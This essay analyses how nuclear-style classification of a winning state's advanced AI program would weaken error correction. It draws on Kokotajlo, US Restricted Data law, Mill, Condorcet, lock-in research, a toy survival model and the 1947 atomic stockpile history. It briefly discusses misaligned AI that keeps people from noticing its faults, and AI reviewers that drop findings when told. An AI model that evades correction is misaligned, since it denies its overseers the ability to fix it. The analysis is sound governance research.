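# How wartime secrecy around advanced AI would weaken error correction after alignment succeeds

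## What could still go wrong after alignment succeeds, and what secrecy would cover

AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what the people in charge of them intend. Much of the writing on advanced AI asks what happens if that work fails, but a pessimistic view holds that mistakes could go uncorrected even if it succeeds, if it does so inside a secret government program. A state that wins a race to advanced AI in wartime will probably hide what it has built, much as the United States hid the atomic bomb. Its AI systems may do what officials intend, but the officials may still be wrong about how the systems will behave in untried situations, how to govern with them, or what goals are worth pursuing. The person who finds a mistake in a decision often had no part in making it. Nuclear-style secrecy keeps such people out, so mistakes would tend to persist, and a powerful enough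 technology might make them permanent. But secrecy also protects the AI from thieves, the public from criminals or terrorists who would misuse it, and the state's lead over its rivals.

In the summer of 2026, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced AI models to nuclear weapons, according to Daily Sabah's *US govt lifts curbs on Anthropic's most advanced AI models*.

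Here, the *winner* is the state or state-backed project that gains a decisive lead in advanced AI. *Alignment success* means that the winner's AI systems reliably pursue what their controllers intend, whether or not those intentions are wise. *Error correction* has three steps: somebody notices a mistake, the people with power to act acknowledge it, and they change course while they still can. It can fail at any step, as when an engineer spots a fault but can't get a hearing, or a president accepts the point ten years too late. By then there may be *lock-in*, meaning that nobody can reverse a choice without great difficulty or harm, if at all. *Outside scrutiny* is examination by people who do not answer to those who made the decision, so an inspector whom the program's director can fire does not qualify.

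### What alignment success leaves behind

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2025) imagines a company that develops AI as good as the best human experts at every mental task, and keeps it secret with the White House's help. A few dozen people assess whether the systems are trustworthy. A similarly small group of executives and officials reads their reports and decides which worries to take seriously. Kokotajlo's main fear is that the AI turns out misaligned and none of these people realizes it. But his list of ways this could happen also includes many that most people wouldn't call technical failures.

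An AI system could end up without some of the goals and constraints its makers wanted, or with others that nobody asked for. It could also have the right ones in a fragile form, so that they give way when circumstances change, perhaps because they depended on a belief that stops being true. Alignment success rules out both failures, since a system with either one does not reliably pursue what its controllers intend.

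Three other problems on the list can remain after alignment succeeds. A system can have a stable version of the intended goals that rests on concepts slightly different from its makers', and the difference can matter a great deal. It can have exactly the intended goals, but with catastrophic side effects that its makers did not foresee. Kokotajlo compares this to complicated contracts, legal codes and constitutions, whose flaws appear only in use. Or it can work just as its makers wished, but reproduce their selfishness, vanity or carelessness about risk on a very large scale. "Fully aligned", as Kokotajlo uses the term, is a much higher standard than alignment success because it requires a system free of all these problems, one that its makers would still endorse if they were more like the people they wished they were.

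The mismatch of concepts is a borderline case, because a system whose idea of "harm" differs from its makers' is arguably not doing what they intend. In practice, it still belongs among the problems that can remain after alignment succeeds. The two ideas can agree in every case anyone has thought of, so the makers would see a system that does what they want and declare success. The disagreement would show only in cases where they had not yet formed an intention.

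Kokotajlo gives rough odds for his types, but he numbers them 0 to 6 there and 1 to 5 in his list, so it is hard to match the odds to the types. On either obvious reading, he gives higher odds to wrong or fragile goals than to the three problems that could remain after alignment succeeds, which implies that a secret project that achieves alignment has already been lucky.

Kokotajlo distinguishes failures that lead a system to stop people from noticing and fixing them from failures that do not. Once alignment succeeds, the system no longer resists in this way, so its controllers could fix the remaining errors by ordering a correction. Whether they do so depends on whether they find out that they are wrong, and on whether anyone is in a position to tell them.

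The remaining errors fall into three groups.

Errors about *the AI systems* are mistakes about how the systems will behave. Suppose the winner puts its AI in charge of the wartime power supply and orders it never to endanger civilians. The AI's notion of a civilian matches everyone else's in every test, but nobody thought to test it on dockers who load army cargo. When fuel runs short, the AI cuts power to a port town because the notion it learned leaves those dockers out.

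*Governance decisions* determine who may use the systems, for what purposes, and with whose oversight. Kokotajlo expects a secret project to face many such decisions: the security team will want AI to work out which employees might be leaking, the lawyers will want help against lawsuits, and someone must decide whether to track who is doing what. If the leadership approves the search for leakers but decides against keeping logs, an official could be running the same search on journalists a year later, with the AI following its instructions throughout.

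*Value choices* concern what the systems should aim for and whose interests count. Kokotajlo raises the possibility that AI systems will complain of mistreatment or claim to be sentient. The winner might decide that such complaints mean nothing, retrain the systems until the complaints stop, and build its economy on billions of copies. If the complaints were well founded, the winner would have committed an enormous wrong even though the systems worked as intended, and the retraining would have erased the most obvious evidence of it.

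On Kokotajlo's list, different concepts and unforeseen side effects are mostly problems with the AI systems, and the makers' vices are mostly problems with value choices. The list, which describes the goals inside a system, doesn't include governance decisions, although he worries about them at length elsewhere in the same essay. The groups overlap, since a vain leader will make bad governance decisions too, but they are worth keeping separate because different evidence exposes the problems in each.

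### Classification, clearance and compartments

*Classification* legally restricts information to people the government has approved. In the United States, it ordinarily begins with a decision by an official, who must hold written authority to classify under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009). The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, which include scientific, technological and economic matters relating to national security. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could do, and the severity of that damage determines whether the information is Confidential, Secret or Top Secret. The official also sets a release date, by default within 10 years and otherwise within 25, with exceptions for information such as the key design concepts of weapons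 of mass destruction.

The order includes some error correction. It forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency, administrative error or embarrassment. Anyone with authorized access who thinks a secret is improper may challenge it, with protection from retribution and a right of appeal to a panel of senior officials from several agencies. These are real safeguards, but only people who already hold the secret can use them, and they can contest only whether the information should be secret, not whether the program is a good idea.

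The order sets three conditions for access to classified information: an agency has found the person eligible (this is the clearance), the person has signed a nondisclosure agreement, and the person has a *need to know*. The executive branch decides who meets the last condition, based on whether the person requires the information for a lawful and authorized government function. A physicist who wants to find out whether a weapons program is a blunder has no need to know in this sense, however well qualified she is, unless the government gives her that job. If it does, she becomes a *cleared reviewer*, an examiner from outside the program who is approved to see its secrets. Agencies may also waive the need-to-know condition for historians and certain former officials, who mostly look at decisions already made.

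*Compartmentalization* narrows access further by showing even approved people only the parts of a secret program that their own task requires. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the civilian scientists who organized American weapons research from 1940 adopted it before the military did for the atomic bomb, largely to convince the armed services that academics could keep a secret. The secretary of their committee later thought that such rigid compartments had been unnecessary. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, then enforced the rule very strictly. Quist notes that it caused a significant delay at least once and allegedly brought the uranium plant at Oak Ridge close to an accidental chain reaction.

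The modern version is the special access program, which the 2009 order reserves for exceptional threats and limits to a "reasonably small" number of people. For the most sensitive programs, an agency head may even exclude everyone at the Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, except its director.

### Restricted Data: secret without a decision

All these rules concern information that the government makes or controls. Nuclear law goes further. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created *Restricted Data*, a category of nuclear information that is secret by subject matter, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept it. As the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry sets out, the 1954 definition has three parts. It takes in whatever anyone knows or finds out about:

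1. atomic weapons, from how engineers design and build them to how armed forces use them;
2. ways of making "special nuclear material", in essence plutonium and enriched uranium;
3. ways of getting energy out of that material.

The 1946 wording was much the same, except that it mentioned the manufacture and use of weapons but not their design. The last part covers civilian power stations, so the definition was never confined to bombs.

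Information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is secret from the moment anyone creates it, without any official having to decide so, which is why people call it *born secret* or "born classified". Under the ordinary rules, a document stays open unless an official classifies it, but a finding about reactor fuel that fits the definition stays secret until the government declassifies it. The Atomic Energy Act calls for continuous review but sets no date on which the secrecy lapses. The 2009 order leaves Restricted Data to the Act and the regulations under it, so the order's own time limits do not apply.

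The Restricted Data category includes private work because it covers "all data" on its subjects, even if the government doesn't own or control it. Quist traces this to an assumption in Congress that a new nuclear discovery might be so important that it had to be controlled immediately. The Act allows a private scientist to discover Restricted Data but not to share it without authorization, and Quist observes that she might not even be allowed to keep her own result. The section of the U.S. Code on *Communication of Restricted Data* applies to whoever holds such information, "lawfully or unlawfully". Disclosing it can bring life imprisonment if the person intends to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and up to ten years if they only have reason to believe it will be used that way.

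Quist recounts that the first draft of the 1946 Act was narrower. It would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technical information, but legislators found the line too hard to draw. Early in 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada. Wilson (2021), in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*, a review of the historian Alex Wellerstein's book on the subject, reports that Groves leaked the news while the congressional committee was at work. Wilson writes that the category might never have existed without the leak.

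Eight years later Congress loosened the rules so that industry could build reactors. The 1946 Act had allowed declassification only where publication would not adversely affect the common defense and security, while the 1954 Act allows it where there is no "undue risk". The policy statement in the U.S. Code's *Control of Information* describes the "free interchange of ideas and criticism" as essential to scientific and industrial progress. So American nuclear law has long recognized that secrecy harms science, but it makes no comparable mention of harm to the government's own judgment.

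The government has seldom used its power over private information. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe, and the magazine destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s, at the Commission's request, four companies gave up private research on gas centrifuges for enriching uranium. In 2001 the Secretary of Energy ruled that a privately developed laser enrichment process called SILEX contained Restricted Data. The Federation of American Scientists at first described SILEX as the only case of its kind, then corrected itself after officials recalled others, including laser fusion work at KMS Fusion in the early 1970s. The rule had already become milder in practice by the time of SILEX, because regulations of 1998 require the Secretary or the Deputy Secretary to decide personally, and in writing,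 before the department treats privately generated information as Restricted Data.

The government has gone to court only once against a private party that refused to comply. In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, used interviews and published sources to piece together an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. *The Progressive*, the magazine that had commissioned it, sent the text to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy, and the department replied that much of it was Restricted Data. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin barred publication of the technical portions. He accepted that some of the material was already public, but found that the article also contained concepts vital to the bomb that he could not locate in any public source. He doubted that anyone could build a bomb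 from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build one sooner.

Warren based his reasoning on error correction, though he did not use the term. He thought that wrongly ruling against the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, while wrongly ruling against the government could open the way to nuclear annihilation. He called this a "disparity of risk". He argued that people can overthrow a dictator, repeal a bad law or correct a judge's mistake, but cannot bring back the dead. He also saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details of a bomb to debate nuclear policy.

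This argument is strong for the hydrogen bomb but applies poorly to the winner of an AI race. It assumes that political mistakes can be reversed, and the fear of lock-in is that they could not be. The claim about technical details is also weaker for AI, because how a model acquired its values is a large part of what citizens would want to argue about, while how a bomb implodes has little bearing on whether a country should own one.

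No higher court ruled on Warren's view. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, records that the government gave up after essentially the same information appeared elsewhere. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit dismissed the appeal on October 1 (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979), and the magazine published the article in November. The power to stop a private author from disclosing a born secret therefore rests on a single trial judge's preliminary ruling.

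### The same rules applied to AI

A winner could hide its own project without a new law, because ordinary classification already covers whatever the government owns, controls or pays for. Classification can also spread through training data. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let companies train models on classified material, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. This would put secrets into the models, and only company staff with a clearance would have access.

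Secrecy is harder to impose on private researchers. Mark and Scher (2025) favor classifying dangerous AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent, but they find in *Governing AI R&D* that no agency now has the authority to do it, so Congress would have to act. Courts would then presume the scheme unconstitutional because it stops speech in advance, unless the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which might be easier in wartime. The Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model which explains how to build a nuclear weapon could be communicating Restricted Data, and that a freely downloadable model containing such knowledge might itself be born secret.

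Suppose Congress did copy the nuclear definition. The AI version might cover all data concerning the design, training or use of advanced AI systems, the production of the models, and their use in the economy. That would include at least five things that a winner holds. The first is the *weights*, the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them has the model. The second is the training methods, which can be used to make another model. The other three are the test results, the document that states which values the model should have, and the records of who instructed it to do what.

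| What the winner holds | Use to a thief or rival | Use to a critic | Errors it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high: a copy is the model | Considerable, but a critic can test a model without taking a copy | The AI systems |
| Training methods | High: a rival can build its own model | Some: they help explain why a model behaves as it does | The AI systems |
| Test results | Mixed: ways around the safeguards help an attacker, while a list of known faults does little for a builder | High | The AI systems |
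| Document stating the model's values | Almost none for building a model | Very high | Value choices |
| Records of who instructed it | None for building a model, though recent ones may reveal military plans | Very high | Governance decisions |

A thief wants the weights and training methods at the top of the table, and an open society has good reason to keep both secret. The values document and last year's instruction records, at the bottom, would bring a foreign laboratory hardly any closer to a model of its own. They are mainly useful to someone who wants to know whether the winner is pursuing the right goals and who has been giving the orders. Kokotajlo, who wants developers to publish far more than they do, makes a similar point about safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe. He says rivals will mostly know the contents already from spying, or will find nothing there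 to help them race faster.

The bottom rows call for some caution. In a war, past instructions to an AI system may reveal how forces will be deployed next, and an enemy who has read the values document could look for situations in which the system will hold back. Test results are even harder to publish safely, since one report can contain both the evidence of a fault and the means of exploiting it. The White House does not plan to publish its framework for assessing frontier models, as Semafor reported in *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, and has so far kept all of it closed. Editors can often separate dangerous details from the rest of a document. For example, the government asked *The Progressive* to delete certain technical passages and did not object to the rest of the article.

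A definition by subject matter, such as "all data concerning" advanced AI, would by default cover the values document as fully as the weights, and officials would have to act to release either one. It would also cover research by people outside the program. If a university researcher with no clearance, working only with a publicly available model, found that it shared the winner's odd notion of a civilian, she could publish that immediately under the ordinary rules. Under a born-secret rule, her finding would be secret as soon as she made it, and she could lawfully show it only to people with authorized access, many of whom would work for the program that had made the mistake.

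## The theoretical case for outside scrutiny, with a worked example

John Stuart Mill defended people in that researcher's position in *On Liberty* (1859), arguing that anyone who silences an opinion assumes their own infallibility. He objected to people deciding a question for everyone else without letting them hear the other side, not to their feeling certain.

Mill argued that a fallible person can act with confidence only if others are free to contradict them. A wartime government would object that nobody expects governments to stop levying taxes or fighting wars because their judgments may be wrong, so they should be able to suppress dangerous opinions on the same terms. Mill anticipated this objection and replied that acting on a belief because it has survived every attempt to refute it is very different from assuming it is true in order to prevent such attempts. On this view, a government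 that hides the grounds for a decision also gives up its best reason for trusting that decision.

He thought that people correct their mistakes through discussion as well as experience, because few facts are clear without explanation. When the winner's AI cuts power to the port town, everyone there knows the lights went out. But nobody can learn from the blackout until someone connects it to a notion of "civilian" that leaves out dockers. Only people who can see the AI's instructions or test its behavior are likely to make that connection.

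Mill also noticed that absolute princes, who are used to deference, tend to feel sure of themselves on nearly every subject, while other people rely on the opinions shared by those around them. They call this the opinion of "the world", but each person's world is only the party, church or class they meet. The staff of a secret program can discuss their work only with one another, so they rely on the agreement of a very small group.

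Mill's argument only partly supports critics of classification. He wrote about suppressing opinions, whereas classification mostly withholds facts and still lets anyone say that the winner is making a mistake. His argument bears on facts too, because he says that facts and arguments must be brought before the mind to have any effect on it. But it doesn't require showing every fact to everyone or publishing the weights. One of his examples of good practice is an insider, the "devil's advocate" who argues against a candidate for sainthood in the Catholic Church. A reviewer with a security clearance could do a similar job, though a critic who answers to the Church would not count as outside scrutiny.

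Karl Popper, who began writing *The Open Society and Its Enemies* as fascism spread across Europe, was more concerned with institutions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted citizens to examine their own values and institutions in the critical spirit of natural science. In *From the archives*, an article for *The Economist*, Popper (1988) complained that political theorists since Plato had been asking who should rule. He thought it more practical to ask how people can get rid of bad rulers without bloodshed and keep them from doing too much harm in the meantime. He considered the power to dismiss a government the best safeguard anyone has found, though he did not claim that majorities are usually right.

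Successful alignment resembles an answer to Plato's question of who should rule, since it settles whose intentions the AI follows. It leaves open Popper's question of how to limit the damage bad rulers can do. If the intentions are bad, or good but mistaken, others still need a way to find out and to make the people who control the AI stop.

Popper thought voters could judge a policy from living with its effects, even if only a few people had devised it. This can work to some extent under secrecy, because the port town can vote against the government that left it in the dark. It works much less well when the effects are hidden too. Journalists may never learn that an official has used the AI to search their messages, and nobody outside the program would know that its AI systems used to complain. But Popper also wrote in the same article that complete openness would be self-defeating.

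### Condorcet's theorem and what compartments do to it

Neither philosopher explains how to work out how many critics are enough. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, partly addressed that question in 1785. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a group votes between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. The chance that the majority is right then rises as the group grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

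Suppose each member of a group is independently right with probability 0.6. In a group of three, the majority is right if all three or exactly two are right, which has probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%. With 101 members, it is about 98%. But if all 101 simply believe the same report, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one person.

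Compartments stop people from copying each other's opinions, but they don't guarantee independent judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistakes if they share evidence, concepts or methods, and that these common causes usually push their errors in the same direction. In a secret program, the same few superiors decide what each compartment needs to know, the same vetting process has approved everyone, and the same leadership decides on their careers. If a briefing omits the dockers, every compartment that receives it will probably overlook them.

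Compartments can also lower each person's chance of being right. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the economic problem is how to use knowledge that nobody holds in full. A compartmentalized program has a similar problem, and its rules forbid the most obvious solution, letting people share what they know. An engineer who sees the AI's commands to the power grid, but not its definition of a civilian, may well conclude that nothing is wrong. If most reviewers are more likely to be wrong than right for this reason, Condorcet's result implies that adding more of them makes a correct majority less likely.

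Outsiders do not meet Condorcet's conditions perfectly either. *The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) shows that the two conditions are hard to defend together. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed everything that influences several voters at once, including the evidence they share. But sometimes that evidence is misleading, and then each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. The encyclopedia therefore rejects the claim that huge groups are infallible and defends the more modest claim that larger groups tend to do better. This means outsiders are most useful when they bring different evidence or a different method, and add very little when they have all read the same press release.

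### What changes when there is a winner

Governments have always made mistakes in secret, but most of those mistakes eventually ended. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman ask what has destabilized regimes in the past and whether it still would once AI can perform every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Their list includes foreign powers, the death of leaders, new technology and internal rebellion. With such AI, the winner of a war would have less to fear from most of these.

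Foreign powers can unsettle a regime without invading it. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that Soviet party members lost faith partly because people in freer countries were so obviously richer and happier. Clearance rules cannot shut out this kind of criticism, because anyone can see how rival countries are doing. The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related point in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI. He writes that a world government or a truly hegemonic country would lose one historically important source of pressure to change. Some of this pressure could survive the AI race, since a decisive lead is not the same as world government, but the winner would be well placed to ignore it.

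Leaders have also needed other people to carry out their orders. As Finnveden and colleagues point out, some coups succeed because soldiers or security forces take part or decline to stop them, and this cannot happen if loyal AI systems do those jobs. Replacing people with these systems also rules out smaller acts of disobedience. An official ordered to search journalists' messages may refuse, delay or tell a newspaper. An aligned AI system runs the search, so successful alignment removes a check that human staff used to provide.

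The evidence on death is more mixed. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by researcher Anders Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could make a set of rules last by training an AI system to understand and enforce a constitution, and giving it authority over the AI that runs the army and the police. The power would store copies of the system in many places and periodically reload the original to check that its successors had not drifted. Finnveden and colleagues add that several systems could decide by majority vote, to filter out random changes. But they note that this redundancy removes *uncorrelated* errors, which is Condorcet's condition again. If the original system does not classify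 dockers as civilians, neither will its copies, and reloading the original to settle a dispute will not reveal the error.

They also consider an institution so afraid of change that it keeps its AI systems away from any argument that might shift their values, or stops philosophical inquiry altogether. Its values could then last even if reflection would show them to be incoherent. They hope few institutions would do this. A winner might drift partway toward this without meaning to, if its secrecy rules happened to keep the most awkward facts from the people who would argue about them.

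All of this could happen even if the leaders were able to change course. According to Forethought's essay, some of the most important cases of lock-in involve powerful people who could change their minds but never do. The aligned winner is one such case. MacAskill also thinks that leaders could extend a short hold on power step by step, using ten secure years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty, a process he calls "lock-in escape velocity". The last good chance to correct an error might therefore come well before anyone has built a system to preserve the error.

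These works do not show that lasting mistakes are likely under secrecy. Finnveden and his co-authors argue mainly that very stable institutions are feasible, and neither they nor MacAskill focuses on classification. They also see some stability as desirable. A society could protect basic rights from change except through a few approved processes, such as voting or moral reflection. A winner that wanted to guard against its own mistakes could try to make outside scrutiny permanent in the same way.

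### How long an error survives

A small model shows how these considerations fit together. Its numbers are chosen to make the mechanism clear and are not estimates.

Suppose the winner has made an error that will become irreversible in *T* years. There are *n* independent groups able to look for it, and each finds it in any given year with probability *p*. If at least one group finds it, the leaders act on the finding with probability *q*. The chance that every group misses the error in a given year is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Multiplying by *q* gives the chance of a correction that year. The error therefore survives all *T* years with probability

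[1 − q(1 − (1 − p)^n)]^T.

Condorcet's voters need a majority, whereas here one discovery is enough, and all the difficulty of convincing the leaders goes into *q*.

Let p = 0.05, q = 0.5 and T = 5. In a fairly open system with twenty groups looking, the chance that somebody finds the error is about 64% a year, the chance that it is corrected is about 32% a year, and the chance that it survives all five years is about 14%. If secrecy leaves only two cleared groups, those chances become about 10%, 5% and 78%.

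To compare this with the benefits of secrecy, suppose there is a 0.3 probability that such an error exists, and that leaving it in place would be as bad as a disaster caused by theft or misuse. Secrecy then raises the chance of a lasting error by 0.3 × (0.78 − 0.14), or about 19 percentage points. Secrecy is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of the other disaster by more than that, which is possible only if that chance would be above 19% without secrecy. The model does not estimate how likely theft is. The threshold rises to 38 points if a permanent error would be twice as bad as theft or misuse, and falls to about 10 if it would be half as bad.

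Scrutiny makes the most difference when lock-in is around six years away, and less when it is much sooner or later. With one year before lock-in, the threshold is 8 points, because even twenty groups will probably fail. With twenty years it is 11 points, because even two groups have a reasonable chance of succeeding in that time.

A less obvious assumption is that every year starts afresh, so if the leaders ignore a finding, somebody has to discover it again. If findings instead stay on the record and the leaders reconsider them each year, the survival rates fall to 6% with twenty groups and 67% with two, but the threshold hardly moves, at 18 points. If the leaders' first answer is final, the rates are 50% and 80%, and the threshold drops to 9 points. Much of the value of scrutiny in this model comes from critics being able to raise a finding again.

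Shared blind spots among the outsiders weaken the case for openness even more. Suppose the twenty outside groups belong to four schools of thought, and members of each school use such similar data and methods that they all miss the same things. The effective *n* is then four, and the error survives with probability 61%. Compared with two independent cleared groups, the open system now justifies a threshold of only 5 points. If the two cleared groups also share their blind spots, they count as one, the error survives with probability 88%, and the threshold is 8 points. So the case for openness depends on how varied the outsiders are, and counting them can overstate it badly.

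### AI reviewers in place of outsiders

A winner might answer that it can replace outsiders with AI reviewers inside the program, which could read every log around the clock without giving secrets to anyone new. Suppose there are two, and each finds the error with probability 0.5 a year, ten times the rate of a human group. (Experiments would have to measure how well AI reviewers really do.) If q stays at 0.5, the error has a 10% chance of surviving five years, slightly lower than with twenty outside groups. If nothing else changed, a winner with good AI could keep its secrets without weakening error correction.

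However, *q* probably would change, because outsiders can press leaders to act as well as find mistakes. A newspaper can run the story again, a legislature can withhold money, and voters can remove the government. An aligned AI reviewer reports the error but drops the matter if its controllers tell it to. If *q* fell to 0.1 because nobody outside could press the leaders, the error would survive with probability 68%. Better AI would not help much, because even if reviewers found the error every year, it would survive with probability 0.9^5, or 59%.

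Mill's remark about absolute princes suggests that leaders might not listen to criticism, and according to Forethought's essay, a dictator need never encounter an opposing view. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that politicians today pick advisers who broadly share their worldview, and ask them how to carry it out rather than whether it is wrong. Leaders could easily use AI advisers in the same way.

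But there are reasons to expect the opposite. Accepting a correction is less embarrassing in private than in public, and a president may trust the program's own AI more than a hostile newspaper. Openness also doesn't guarantee that leaders will act on a warning. If *q* is 0.1 for everyone, twenty outside groups leave the error in place with probability 72%. The two AI reviewers match twenty outside groups at the original settings once *q* reaches about 0.43. So a defender of secrecy has to believe that leaders who could ignore a warning without consequences would still act on it in more than two years out of five. That might be true of some leaders, but it seems a strong assumption.

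The reviewers may also share blind spots. If both are copies of one model and miss the same errors, they count as a single reviewer, and the survival rate rises from 10% to 24% even with *q* at 0.5. Adding more copies would not lower it. The problem is worse if the reviewer learned its concepts from the same data as the system under review, because it would then have the same odd notion of a civilian, and its *p* for that error could be close to zero. Finnveden and colleagues suggest giving several copies different summaries of a case, with the evidence in different orders, and having them discuss it. This should remove some errors caused by how the case is presented, but it cannot give the copies a concept that none of them learned.

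| Who looks for the error | Effective *n* | *p* | *q* | Chance the error survives five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty independent outside groups | 20 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 14% |
| Twenty outside groups in four schools of thought | 4 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 61% |
| Two independent cleared groups | 2 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 78% |
| Two independent AI reviewers | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Two copies of one AI reviewer | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 24% |
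| Two independent AI reviewers, leaders under no pressure | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 68% |

### If debate does not correct values

The argument so far assumes that a critic could in principle demonstrate every error. That is reasonable for errors in an AI system's notion of a civilian, but less so for errors in value choices. Condorcet's theorem applies only where one answer is correct, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that people would agree on the right values even with plenty of time and superintelligent advice.

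They think that present agreement is misleading. Nearly everyone wants health, wealth and autonomy, because these are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of them, they will turn to what they value for its own sake, and there they may differ enormously. People also haven't done much moral reflection yet, so their views have had little chance to diverge, just as two walkers who leave the same spot are bound to be close together after 10 metres but could be far apart after 100 miles.

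Past moral progress does not reassure them much either. It may owe much to historical accident, or to values that happened to suit industrial economies. It also often depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and designers could build digital minds that never complain.

Moorhouse and MacAskill then argue that if there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the truth may strike most people as so strange that they would not want to act on it, even if they came to believe it. If there are no such facts, they see little reason to expect people with different starting points and ways of reflecting to reach the same moral views. In either case, public debate might leave the winner's values no better than before. This doesn't contradict MacAskill's remark, in the essay on persistence, that moral progress often depends on open debate, since debate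 could be necessary without being enough.

If they are right, much of the case for scrutiny survives. Questions about how the AI systems behave have correct answers whatever the truth about morality, and so do many questions about governance, such as whether an official has used the AI to search journalists' messages. Value choices also rest partly on facts. For example, whether the winner retrained its AI systems until they stopped complaining is a factual question, even if what it owes them is not. Forethought's essay on convergence grants that much apparent moral disagreement comes from disagreement about facts, and that some may come from reasoning errors that people would recognize once someone pointed them out. In the model, if a third of the 0.3 probability concerns pure value errors that scrutiny cannot reduce, the threshold falls from 19 points to about 13.

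Pure value choices need a different argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill put more hope in compromise than in agreement. If most people care little about digital minds but could treat them well without giving up much, a minority who care a great deal could offer something in return. They warn that concentrated power makes good compromises less likely, because a small group may not include anyone with the right values. Secrecy adds a more basic obstacle, since people can hardly bargain over how the winner treats its AI systems if they don't know how it treats them now.

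Openness is also risky here, because publishing the winner's values might help an extortionist threaten what the winner cares about. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that even a few carried-out threats could destroy much of the future's value. But if values never converge, outsiders are needed mainly to speak for interests that the leaders do not share. A cleared reviewer is poorly suited to that role, because the government chose her for technical skill and she is not allowed to tell the public what she has seen.

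## What the nuclear archives show about a winner that kept its secrets

No state has yet won a race to advanced AI, and the closest precedent is probably the United States between August 1945 and August 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb and kept most of its wartime secrecy. The comparison is loose in places, because an atomic bomb cannot run a police force, as advanced AI might, and the American monopoly lasted only four years. But American leaders still had to decide how to govern with the new technology, what they could justify doing in its name, and how far to trust the machines. They made mistakes in all three areas, and historians can now read much of what they wrote at the time.

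### The number in the blank space

In early April 1947 the United States probably had the parts for about seven atomic bombs, and none were assembled. By then President Truman was taking a harder line with the Soviet Union, and the rest of the world assumed that he had a formidable atomic arsenal. *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), describes how the Commission reported the size of the stockpile to Truman. The Commission, a civilian agency, had taken over the bomb program from the army that January and spent three months working out what it had inherited. On April 3 its members went to the White House, where their chairman, David Lilienthal, gave Truman a short paper that described the supply of bombs as "very small" and left a blank for the number, which Lilienthal said aloud. The civilian teams who knew how to assemble the bombs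 had broken up, and the soldiers who were supposed to replace them were still in training.

Truman was visibly shocked. The law required him to decide every year how many weapons the country should make, but he could hardly do so from the papers his officials sent him. In one that he read two weeks later, the Secretaries of War and the Navy called the supply inadequate without giving its size and asked him to approve the current production program without describing it. Lilienthal again supplied the figures in person. Truman then asked him to keep the paper at the Commission because it was too sensitive even for the White House files.

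Congress knew less. While Truman was reading on April 3, the Senate was voting on whether to send the nominations back to committee so that the FBI could investigate the commissioners and their staff. Senators had argued for days about whether Lilienthal was soft on communism. He won the vote 52 to 38, but the debate had left the Commission without a firm mandate to fix anything.

Hardly any of those senators can have known how few bombs there were. Brien McMahon was the principal author of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and had sat on the congressional committee on atomic energy since its creation. In January 1949, just after becoming the committee's chairman, he admitted in a speech that he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*. He asked his audience whether the number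 was five, fifty or five hundred. He had not decided whether the government should publish the number.

The committee that voted on the Commission's money was no better informed. Lilienthal testified to it in secret in February 1948. The Ashburton Guardian's *Atomic Bombs* (1948) reported that, according to members, he had told them of "an adequate supply" but given no exact figures. Eleven months earlier he had signed the paper that called the supply inadequate. Perhaps the stock had grown enough in between to justify the change, but the members had no way to check.

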